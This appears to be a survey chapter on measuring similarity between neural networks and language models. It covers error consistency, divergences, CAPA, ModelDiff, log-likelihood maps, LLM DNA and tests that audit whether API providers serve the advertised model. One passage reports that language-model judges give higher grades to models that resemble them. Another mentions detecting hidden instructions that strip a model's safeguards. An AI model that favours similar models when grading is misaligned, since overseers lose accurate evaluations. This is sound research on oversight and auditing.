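Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied kappa to whether each answer is correct, and called the result error consistency. Two networks now agree on a probe if both are right or both are wrong. With accuracies a_f and a_g, the expected agreement is

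p_e = a_f · a_g + (1 − a_f)(1 − a_g)

The table shows two classifiers that are each right on 900 of 1,000 probes.

| | Expected if errors are independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Only f right | 90 | 50 |
| Only g right | 90 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Agree on correctness | 820 | 900 |

The observed agreement of 90% is 8 points above the expected 82%, out of a possible 18, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. The networks share five times as many errors as independent ones would. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, for equally accurate classifiers, kappa can be read as the proportion of probes on which one copies the other's result, right or wrong. Here, it is as if g copied f's result on 44% of the probes and was independently right 90% of the time on the rest.

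Kappa is harder to interpret when the accuracies differ. If f is right on 95% of probes and g on 75%, they agree on correctness at most 80% of the time, against an expected 72.5%. Kappa then can't exceed about 0.27, even if g misses every probe that f misses. Kappa is 0 if only one network is perfect and undefined if both are. Error consistency therefore works best for networks of similar accuracy that still make a fair number of mistakes.

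Geirhos and colleagues used kappa to compare sixteen convolutional networks with people. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, kappa averaged 0.331 between pairs of people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, scored 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50, so the two networks made much the same mistakes. Klein and colleagues later confirmed the general gap between people and machines, though many of the reported differences between vision models were within sampling error.

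Because it corrects for accuracy, error consistency can hide how many errors two networks share. This matters if one network is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. If r is the correlation between their errors, the share of probes on which both are wrong is

e_f · e_g + r · √(e_f(1 − e_f) · e_g(1 − e_g))

When the error rates are equal, r is the same as kappa, and the share of joint errors in the example above is 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or 5%. Replacing g with a network that is wrong 20% of the time raises that share to 5.6%, even though the new network's errors are less correlated with f's (r = 0.3).

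In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two language models accept the same false claim. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its hidden activations. Errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% versus 9.8%). With a second type of classifier, the correlation was again lower across families (0.35 versus 0.42), but the share was slightly higher (8.9% versus 8.4%).

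### Comparing whole probability distributions

Comparing networks only by the labels they choose can exaggerate a tiny difference or hide a large one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each for a task with two classes. The outputs (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) are nearly identical but lead to different labels. Networks that output (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) both choose the first class, though one is almost certain and the other is close to guessing.

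Three scores detect such differences in confidence. One is the familiar squared distance between outputs, and the other two are divergences. If f_c and g_c are the probabilities the two networks give to class c, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(f ‖ g) = Σ_c f_c · ln(f_c / g_c)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence first averages the two distributions, m = (f + g)/2, and then measures how far each is from that average:

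JS(f, g) = ½ KL(f ‖ m) + ½ KL(g ‖ m)

Each score is then averaged over the probes. For Goel and colleagues' two examples, they come out as follows.

| | (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) | (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | No | Yes |
| Squared distance | 0.0008 | 0.46 |
| KL, first to second | 0.0008 | 0.62 |
| KL, second to first | 0.0008 | 1.57 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0002 | 0.19 |

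If two networks responded to every probe as in the first column, their disagreement rate would be 100%, even though their probabilities are almost the same. If they responded as in the second column, the rate would be zero.

Squared distance is the simplest of the three, and it works for outputs that aren't probabilities, such as a predicted temperature. However, it gives little weight to rare outcomes. If f gives a dangerous diagnosis a probability of 1% and g gives it 0.01%, that diagnosis adds less than 0.0001 to the squared distance. It adds 0.046 to KL(f ‖ g), which depends on the ratio of the probabilities.

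KL divergence measures how much worse, on average, g's probabilities predict answers drawn from f than f's own probabilities do. This makes it a natural choice when f is a reference, for instance when engineers train a small network to imitate a larger one. It is infinite if g gives zero probability to an answer that has nonzero probability under f. Jensen–Shannon divergence is more convenient when neither network is the reference, because it is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

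None of these scores corrects for accuracy. Two accurate classifiers put most of their probability on the right class, so their divergence will be low even if their mistakes are unrelated.

Spearman's rank correlation, which Farmahinifarahani and Lopes applied to noise probes, ignores the size of the probabilities and compares only how the two networks rank the probes for each class. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of probe i and there are no ties, the formula is

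ρ = 1 − 6 · Σᵢ dᵢ² / (N(N² − 1))

The final score is the average of ρ over the classes. Two networks can get a score of 1 and still disagree on every label. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are the only classes, and f gives "cat" probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on four probes, while g gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The probes rank in the same order for both networks, so ρ is 1 for each class, but f labels every probe "cat" and g labels every probe "dog".

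Rank correlation is useful when networks might express the same judgement with different levels of confidence. But on ordinary data, it gives the order of two negligible probabilities, such as 0.00001 and 0.00002, no less weight than the order of 0.3 and 0.6.

### CAPA: probabilities with a correction for accuracy

Error consistency corrects for accuracy but ignores confidence, and it treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues designed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to fix both problems, mainly for language models answering multiple-choice questions. CAPA starts from the probability that the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

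c_obs = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σ_o f_o(pᵢ) · g_o(pᵢ)

where o runs over the answer options for question pᵢ. For the chance level, let a_f and a_g now be the average probability that each model gives to the correct option. CAPA assumes that independent models would spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. If every question has k options, then

c_exp = a_f · a_g + (1 − a_f)(1 − a_g) / (k − 1)

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

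If a model outputs only its answer, one can still compute CAPA by giving that answer a probability of 1 and the other options 0. For the two classifiers with 90% accuracy, c_exp is 0.81 + 0.01/9, or about 0.811, if there are ten classes. Both are right on 85% of probes and both are wrong on 5%. If their answers always match on that 5%, c_obs is 0.90 and CAPA is 0.47. If their answers there always differ, c_obs is 0.85 and CAPA is 0.21. Error consistency is 0.44 in both cases.

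The assumption about wrong answers is questionable, because some are far more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two unrelated models could choose the same tempting wrong answer, and CAPA would count this as similarity beyond chance. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares CAPA with another chance-corrected measure of shared errors and attributes CAPA's higher scores to this assumption.

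CAPA can also be low for identical models. Suppose two copies of a model answer questions with two options, and always give the correct one a probability of 0.7. Then c_obs and c_exp are both 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so CAPA is zero. Answers drawn from the two copies' probabilities would match no more often than chance predicts. Jensen–Shannon divergence is better for checking whether two models output the same probabilities.

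### What CAPA found as models improved

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and measured each model's average similarity to other developers' models in its group, which reduced the chance that the compared models were derived from one another. On both sets of test questions, more accurate models had clearly higher CAPA scores, meaning that their mistakes were more alike than their accuracies alone would predict.

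Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* using a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether the models came from the same company.

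The questions themselves may partly explain both results. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may come from trick questions or faulty answer keys, where any good model would give the same "wrong" answer. Goel and colleagues found similarity only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty is probably not the main cause. Faulty keys could still be a factor.

Shared errors matter when people use one model to grade or supervise another. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without showing them the right answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, at 51% against 41%. All nine judges gave higher grades to models that were more similar to them as measured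 by CAPA, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Voting also helps less when models make similar errors. In the test on Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

### ModelDiff: comparing networks with different labels

All the scores so far need matching columns. They can't compare a classifier of 1,000 everyday objects with a classifier of 102 kinds of flower, even if someone built the second by retraining the first. *ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by first comparing each network's own responses with one another.

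1. Take n ordinary inputs x₁, …, x_n for one of the networks.
2. Alter each input slightly to get x′ᵢ, choosing changes that have a large effect on that network's output and that produce varied outputs across the set.
3. Give every pair to both networks, and measure how far apart each network's own two responses are: vᵢ(f) = dist(f(xᵢ), f(x′ᵢ)).
4. Collect the n distances into a decision distance vector for each network, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

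Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction. The distance in step 3 is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two responses. Each network produces n distances, however many classes it has.

For instance, if three alterations move f's output by 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, and g's by 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6, the similarity is above 0.99, because both networks are sensitive to the same alterations. A network whose output moves by 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 has a similarity of 0.30 to f.

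Step 2 matters because responses to ordinary inputs are weak evidence of whether one network was derived from another. Any good image classifier will respond similarly to two photos of cats and differently to a cat and a dog. The altered inputs exploit peculiarities of one network's decision boundaries, which a network derived from it tends to share.

Li and colleagues tested this on 144 pairs in which one network came from the other. They counted a result as correct if the pair was more similar than all 71 reference pairs of unrelated networks. ModelDiff was correct for 132 pairs, or 91.7%, including every pair in which the second network had been retrained for a new task.

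All 12 failures were "stolen" networks, which had a different architecture from the original and were trained on its outputs. ModelDiff succeeded with 12 networks that imitated an original of the same architecture, but those had also learned from the original's hidden activations. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the different architecture or training without the hidden activations caused the failures.

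The decision distance vector does not record the direction in which an output moves. If g is a copy of f with the labels "cat" and "dog" swapped, the two vectors are identical and the similarity is 1. Ignoring direction is useful for detecting a shared origin, but it makes ModelDiff unsuitable for checking whether two networks give the same answers. The scores also need a baseline, because distances are never negative and so even unrelated vectors can look similar. If their entries are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cosine similarity is typically about 0.75.

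### A map of networks during training

Researchers can also turn a table of distances between many networks into a map. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) did this for image classifiers at many stages of training in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, varying the architecture, size, training method and random starting weights. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave them 151,407 models.

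The probes were the 50,000 training images, and the score was the Bhattacharyya distance:

d_B(f, g) = −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln( Σ_c √(f_c(pᵢ) · g_c(pᵢ)) )

The inner sum measures the overlap of the two distributions on one image, and is 1 when they are identical. Some distances are based on the total overlap, which is the product over all images. Even if the overlap is 0.99 on every image, the product over 50,000 images is about 10⁻²¹⁸, so nearly all pairs of models would appear to be as far apart as possible. The Bhattacharyya distance avoids this problem by averaging the logarithms, and is 0.01 in this example.

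Mao and colleagues then gave each model coordinates that reproduce these distances. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in the distances, measured by explained stress, and fifty captured 98%, even though each model's predictions consist of 450,000 independent numbers. For predictions on 10,000 test images, three dimensions captured 63%.

Different networks also followed similar paths through this space. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of similar design, but faster. Some networks first learned random labels, which put them in unusual places on the map, but they soon joined the common path when training switched to the correct labels. The paths differed most clearly by architecture, then by training algorithm. On test images the architectures were further apart, and networks of the same architecture tended to make the same mistakes.

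Some of the map's coordinates reduce the distance between two points instead of adding to it, so models that look far apart on the map can have very similar predictions. Mao and colleagues therefore based their comparisons on the full table of distances.

All the networks were learning the same labels for the same images, which may explain much of the pattern. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) analyses linear models, whose training can be worked out mathematically, and argues that the paths need few dimensions because the task has a simple structure, not because the networks lack flexibility. If so, two networks can be close on the map because they learned the same task, even if they have little else in common.

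## Summarising language models by their responses to text

For each probe, a classifier outputs a short list of probabilities, one per class. Given any text, a language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, it draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Language models' replies are hard to compare. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible replies of 50 tokens, too many to list with their probabilities. Replies also vary from run to run. This can happen even when the software always takes the most probable token, because rounding errors depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model gave 80 different outputs to the same input in 1,000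 such runs. Different models also divide text into tokens differently. One may have a single token for "Biden" while another uses "Bi" and then "den", so the columns of their next-token probabilities don't correspond.

One can compare language models by the text they generate or by the probabilities they assign to the same finished texts.

### PhyloLM: comparing the first few characters

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, let the models write, but only a few characters at a time. They borrowed a formula that geneticists use to measure how far two populations share the same gene variants. Unfinished lines of text take the place of genes, and the models' continuations take the place of variants. If P₁(a|c) is the frequency with which model 1 continues context c with a, the similarity of two models is

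S = Σ P₁(a|c) · P₂(a|c) / √( Σ P₁(a|c)² · Σ P₂(a|c)² )

where each sum runs over all contexts and continuations. This is the cosine similarity of the two tables of frequencies. For models with different tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens), the method compares the first four characters instead of the first token. "Biden" then counts as "Bide" however a model divides it.

The contexts are lines of mathematical text or computer code, cut off between the 20th and the 100th character. A context like "May the force be with" would not help distinguish between models, because every model continues it with "you".

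Yax and colleagues chose 128 contexts with 32 continuations each, or 4,096 queries per model. Using fewer continuations makes models look more different than they are. For example, if every context has four equally likely continuations, two copies of the same model compared on one continuation per context match a quarter of the time, so S is about 0.25 instead of 1. With 32 continuations, S is about 0.91.

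The method correctly reconstructed the family tree of five models derived from Mistral 7B, and it mostly grouped 111 open and 45 closed models into their known families. The similarities also predicted benchmark scores for model families left out of the training data, with an average correlation of 0.68. But chat services add hidden markers around the user's text, so the models do not all continue the same context. Yax and colleagues could treat only 14 of the 45 closed models as comparable with the open ones.

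### Log-likelihood vectors

Scoring fixed texts avoids random sampling altogether. Oyama and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, give every model the same N texts. If a model divides text x into tokens y₁, …, y_n, its log-likelihood for that text is

ℓ(x) = Σₜ ln p(yₜ | all earlier tokens)

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly this text. Each model uses its own tokenizer, but the result is one number per text, so the columns match. The N numbers form the model's log-likelihood vector.

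Two rounds of centring follow. The first subtracts each model's average over all texts from its row, which removes any overall tendency to assign the texts higher or lower probabilities. The second subtracts each text's average over all models. This leaves the distances between models unchanged but makes single entries easier to read. A positive entry means that the model assigns that text a higher probability than the average model does, after adjusting for each model's overall tendency.

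The squared distance between two centred vectors, divided by N, is the variance of the difference between the models' log-likelihoods. Oyama and colleagues show that this variance approximates twice the KL divergence:

2 · KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) ≈ Var[ ℓ₁(x) − ℓ₂(x) ]

Here is an example with four texts.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, log-likelihood | −600 | −500 | −700 | −650 | −612.5 |
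| Model 2, log-likelihood | −620 | −500 | −730 | −640 | −622.5 |
| Difference | 20 | 0 | 30 | −10 | 10 |
| Difference after centring | 10 | −10 | 20 | −20 | 0 |

The variance is (100 + 100 + 400 + 400)/4 = 250, so the estimated divergence is 125 nats per text. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

It may seem odd that a variance should measure KL divergence, which is defined as an average. The proof uses the theory of exponential families, but a shorter argument gives the idea. Let d(x) = ℓ₁(x) − ℓ₂(x), and let E₁ stand for the average over texts written by model 1. KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) is then E₁[d]. Since p₂(x) = p₁(x) · e^(−d(x)) and the probabilities of model 2 add up to 1,

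E₁[ e^(−d) ] = 1

If the models are close, d is small and e^(−d) is roughly 1 − d + d²/2. Substituting this gives

E₁[d] ≈ ½ · E₁[d²]

The left side is the KL divergence, which is so small that its square is negligible, so E₁[d²] is nearly equal to the variance of d. The variance of d over the probe texts is also nearly equal to this if the texts come from a distribution close to both models.

The argument therefore assumes that both models lie near the distribution that produced the texts. If they don't, the estimate can be inaccurate. Suppose there are only two possible texts, drawn from model 1, which gives each a probability of 0.5. If model 2 gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the true divergence and the estimate are both 0.0050. If model 2 gives 0.99 and 0.01, the true divergence is 1.61 in one direction and 0.64 in the other, while the estimate is 2.64.

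Real models are often far apart in this sense, because small differences at each token add up over a long text. The exact divergence between whole-text distributions is too hard to compute, so Oyama and colleagues checked the approximation against a token-by-token estimate, using 287 models with the same tokenizer. The correlation was 0.904, so the distances are a good guide to which pairs are closer, but this doesn't show that their absolute values are right.

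### A map of 1,018 models

The study covered 1,018 models: 1,000 popular ones with 1 to 13 billion parameters from a public leaderboard, and 18 from the DeepSeek series. The texts came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other writing. Oyama and colleagues cut it into chunks of at most 1,024 bytes and drew 10,000 at random. Scoring all 10,000 chunks with a 7-billion-parameter model took about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

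Longer texts give larger divergences, so the results need a common unit. The chunks averaged 972.3 bytes, so a divergence of 1,000 nats per chunk is 1.028 nats, or 1.484 bits, per byte. In principle, the figure in bits is the number of extra bits needed to store each byte of one model's text with a code designed for the other. The 125 nats in the four-text example would be 0.19 bits per byte at this length.

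The nearest neighbour of Meta's Llama 3 8B was another upload with almost the same name, at practically zero distance. Nine of its ten nearest neighbours had Llama 3 in their names, and all ten were within 0.33 bits per byte. The ten nearest neighbours of Google's code model CodeGemma 2B were all code models from other developers, and the closest was 2.5 bits per byte away. Being nearest neighbours is therefore weak evidence that two models share an ancestor unless the distance between them is also small.

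A linear regression on the centred vectors predicted each model's average score on six benchmarks with a correlation of 0.976. PhyloLM's correlation was 0.68, but the two tests divided the models differently. Yax and colleagues held out whole families. Oyama and colleagues split the models at random, and they warn that this may have made prediction easier because a test model could have near-copies in the training data.

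The choice of texts also affects the results. Models trained on the Pile gave the chunks higher probabilities than expected from their benchmark scores, possibly because they had seen the chunks in training. Subtracting each model's average removes much of this advantage. Someone mainly interested in code models could add more code to the texts to map those models in more detail.

### Typical distances

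*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) used the same 10,000 chunks to measure how far apart models usually are. The first four rows below come from Pythia, a set of models whose developers released many checkpoints (copies saved during training). Quantisation means storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory.

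| Comparison | Divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01–0.05 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, early in training | 0.05–0.1 |
| Same model trained from different random seeds | about 0.1 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.15–1.7 |
| Before and after fine-tuning (median) | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantisation (median) | 0.44 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantisation (median) | 0.49 |
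| Random pairs of the same type, such as Llama 2 (median) | 0.95 |
| Random pairs of any type (median) | 2.2 |

The ordering is mostly as expected, but quantising a model seems to change it four times as much as retraining it from a new random seed. That would be very surprising if the numbers were exact. However, the comparisons used different models, and the Pythia models were trained on the Pile, so they lie closer to the distribution of the probe texts, where the approximation works best. Kishino and colleagues also estimate the entropy of the texts at only about 0.71 bits per byte, so a true divergence of 2.2 between typical models is implausible. The table is probably best read as a rough ranking.

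The same vectors show that a model's outputs can stabilise while its weights keep changing. Late in Pythia's training, the squared distance between weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the squared distance between log-likelihood vectors grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.2. Ten times as many steps would therefore increase the squared distance between weights about tenfold, but the squared distance between log-likelihood vectors by a factor of only about 1.6.

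### Domain averages and prompts

*Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) reduces the ten thousand numbers per model to 17 averages, one for each domain of the Pile, such as GitHub or arXiv. It uses these averages to choose training data meant to make a small model more like a target model. The method multiplies each domain's share of the data by e^(target's average − small model's average), then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If the target's average is higher by 1.7 nats per token on code and by 1.0 on every other domain, code's share roughly doubles relative to the rest, because e^0.7 is about 2.

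This brought a model of 124 million parameters closer to Gemma 2B and CodeGemma 2B than the Pile's usual mixture did. Training the model directly on the target's output probabilities still worked better where possible. The 17 averages can't show differences within a domain, such as one model being better at Python and another at Java.

People mostly use language models by prompting them, so *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* scores a fixed response y to a prompt x by ln p(y|x) for each of 552 models. Adding "Let's think step by step" to every prompt moved the models in a similar direction on the map, and so did repeating the prompt. Making both changes moved them by roughly the sum of the two shifts.

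A variant subtracts ln p(y), the score of the response without its prompt, to measure how much the prompt raises the probability of the response. This can reveal training effects that are not apparent from the raw score. After one version of Llama 3.1 was trained further on the Tulu 3 dataset, its average log-likelihood for responses from that dataset fell by 24, but the part due to the prompt rose by 2.4.

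### LLM DNA

All these vectors require the probability that a model assigns to a text it didn't generate, which many commercial services don't provide. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses only the models' replies. Its procedure has five steps.

1. Take 600 prompts, 100 from each of six benchmarks of reading, common sense and general knowledge.
2. Give each prompt to the model and record its reply.
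3. Convert each reply into a vector with a sentence-embedding model, a separate network that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors.
4. Join the 600 vectors end to end.
5. Multiply the result by a fixed matrix of random numbers to get a much shorter vector, the model's "DNA".

Step 3 lets "holiday" and "vacation" count as nearly the same answer. The random matrix is the same for every model, so a new model can be added without recomputing the others.

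Wu and colleagues prove that such a DNA exists. For any finite set of K models, there is a map into a space of L dimensions such that

c₁ · d(f, g) ≤ |DNA(f) − DNA(g)| ≤ c₂ · d(f, g)

for every pair f and g, where d is the distance between the models as functions. The number of dimensions L needs to grow only with the logarithm of K, although it must be larger if c₁ and c₂ are to be close together. A random projection has this property with high probability.

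The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It applies the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which holds for any finite set of points in a space of any dimension, whatever the points represent. The theorem shows that step 5 can reduce the dimension of the vectors while roughly preserving the distances between them, but it doesn't show that the vectors describe the models well.

That depends on steps 1 to 3. In the theorem, d covers every possible input up to some length, and each output is a list of scores for every possible reply. The procedure replaces these with 600 prompts and an embedding of one reply to each. A bound on sampling error applies to prompts drawn independently from a chosen distribution, so at best the distance describes average behaviour on prompts like those in the six benchmarks. It can miss a model that behaves differently only when someone asks for medical advice, and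 any difference that the embedding model does not capture.

Wu and colleagues tested how much the prompts matter by computing DNA twice for the same models, once from two of the benchmarks and once from two others. The distances between pairs of models had a correlation of 0.78 across the two versions, so one set of distances accounts for only about 61% of the variation in the other. They nonetheless conclude that the structure does not depend on the sampled data.

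### Detecting related models, even with random words

DNA did well at detecting which models are related. From 305 models, Wu and colleagues collected 83 pairs with a documented relationship and 83 random pairs that they assumed were unrelated. A classifier based on DNA and trained on 80% of the pairs got 91.9% of the rest right, compared with 74.2% for one based on PhyloLM distances. Guessing that models from the same organisation are related was right 59.3% of the time.

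They then replaced the prompts with 600 strings of 100 random English words, which worked about as well as real questions. Accuracy was 94.9%, slightly higher than with the questions, but the difference is well within the variation between runs, since each test set had only about 33 pairs.

Comparing language models by their responses to gibberish makes sense if related models share tendencies that show up in any reply. But as with the noise probes for image classifiers, models that respond similarly to gibberish may respond differently to real questions.

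A further experiment suggests that DNA distances are hard to interpret as amounts of change. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on just 10 maths examples moved its DNA by 0.69, while 10,000 examples moved it by 0.80. The effect of the first 10 examples may be so large partly because a small change early in a reply can easily alter everything after it.

### Model Equality Testing

Many companies sell access to the same open model through an API, an interface for sending requests over the internet. A company might save money by quantising the model or replacing it with a smaller one. A customer can check for this by sending prompts to the API, running the published model on the same prompts, and testing whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same distribution.

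Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by counting matching positions. For two replies y and y′ to the same prompt, k(y, y′) is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = average k within the reference replies + average k within the API's replies − 2 × average k between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the MMD close to zero. Repeatedly drawing both sets from the reference model and recomputing the MMD shows how large it can get by chance.

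Counting matching positions is less demanding than looking for identical replies, which might never occur in a small sample, but it compares replies only one position at a time. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. The models never give the same answer, but the average number of matching positions is 1 both within each model and between the two, so the MMD is zero.

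Gao and colleagues ran simulations with 25 prompts, each asking for a continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and about 10 replies of up to 50 tokens per prompt. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test's median power, the chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4% across five models with various kinds of quantisation and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text). The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from full-precision ones.

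Comparing models with different tokenizers requires matching characters instead of tokens, which lowers the test's statistical power. Even so, the test detected every replacement by a model from a different family. For closely related models such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, its power was about 75%.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 API endpoints (each a model offered by a particular company) for four Llama models in summer 2024. They accepted either full-precision or 16-bit weights, so they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. The test flagged 11 endpoints. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A flag indicates a difference in the distribution of replies, but the answers aren't necessarily worse. On a coding benchmark, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences.

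### The rank-based uniformity test

Sending the same prompt ten times could alert a dishonest company, which might then use the real model for those requests. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt only once.

1. Send 100 prompts from real conversations to the API, once each.
2. Have a trusted copy of the model write 100 replies to each prompt.
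3. Score every reply with the trusted copy. At each position, rank all possible tokens from most to least probable, look up the rank of the token in the reply, and average the logarithms of these ranks.
4. For each prompt, find where the API's score falls among the 100 reference scores.

If sᵢ is the API's score on prompt i and sᵢⱼ are the m reference scores, the position is

rᵢ = (1/m) · ( number of j with sᵢⱼ < sᵢ + Uᵢ × number of j with sᵢⱼ = sᵢ )

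where Uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API serves the same model, its reply is just one more draw from the same distribution, so rᵢ is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A model that writes less predictable text would produce too many values near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test puts the n values in order, r₍₁₎ to r₍ₙ₎, and measures how far they are from being evenly spread:

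ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ )²

Zhu and colleagues also considered companies that replace the model for only some requests. They varied the share of replaced requests from 0 to 100% and averaged the detection power over that range. Each test was limited to 100 API calls, which the MMD test used to get 10 replies to each of 10 prompts.

| Replaced by | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
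| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |

With a 5% false-alarm rate, a useless test would score 0.05, so neither test could reliably detect 8-bit quantisation. This result is another reason to doubt the absolute values in Kishino and colleagues' scale. A divergence of 0.44 bits per byte would add up to about 50 bits over a 30-token reply, enough to make single replies easy to tell apart. The studies used different models and texts, but the gap between that figure and the test results is very large.

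The rank-based test did better with hidden instructions designed to remove a model's safeguards, scoring between 0.86 and 0.90. It also avoided a false alarm in a test of commercial services. One service left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. The MMD test flagged this service every time, but only 21% of the time once the researchers put the space back. The rank-based test flagged it only 19% of the time without the correction.

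Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a company that knows exactly how it works. Their test also needs a trusted copy of the model, which rules out closed models such as GPT or Claude. *KBF* (2026) instead uses the developer's official API as the reference. It uses questions that are near the limits of a model's knowledge but that the model still answers consistently. Across 16 endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions tested, with no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

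### Partial substitution and honest variation

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes full substitution from dilution, in which only a fraction ε of requests go to a cheaper model. The replies then follow the distribution

Q = (1 − ε) · P + ε · R

where P is the advertised model and R the cheaper one. If ε is 10%, only about 10 of 100 test replies come from the wrong model, and many of those may look perfectly ordinary.

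A more sensitive test will detect small amounts of dilution, but also harmless differences in hardware and software. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore tests whether an endpoint falls outside the range of legitimate ways to serve a model, rather than whether it matches one reference exactly. It stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 plain honest endpoints and detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests.

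### DiFR: checking each token

A company that cooperates can make checking much easier by revealing the random seed, the number that determines all the "random" draws. Token-DiFR, one of two methods introduced by Karvonen and colleagues, uses the seed to work out which token the model should have picked. Many systems choose a token by adding random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a temperature T, to the model's score ℓᵢ for each token, and picking the highest total:

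chosen token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

A higher temperature makes the choice of token more random. Since the seed fixes the noise, a verifier with a trusted copy of the model can compute the same totals for each position in the company's reply. The DiFR score is the gap between the highest total and the total of the token the company returned.

For example, suppose T is 1, the trusted copy gives "cat" a score of 2.0 and "dog" 1.9, and the noise is 0.3 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog". The totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so the model should pick "dog". If the company's quantised model gives "dog" 1.75, the total for "dog" falls to 2.25 and the company returns "cat". The DiFR score for that token is 0.1.

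When the company was honest, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and most of the other differences were small. Averaging the scores over 300 tokens was enough to detect 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes, such as storing the model's short-term working data in 8 bits, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

Activation-DiFR instead compares compressed hidden activations, and needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation. However, the company must record and send the activations, which can't be used to verify that it sampled the tokens honestly.

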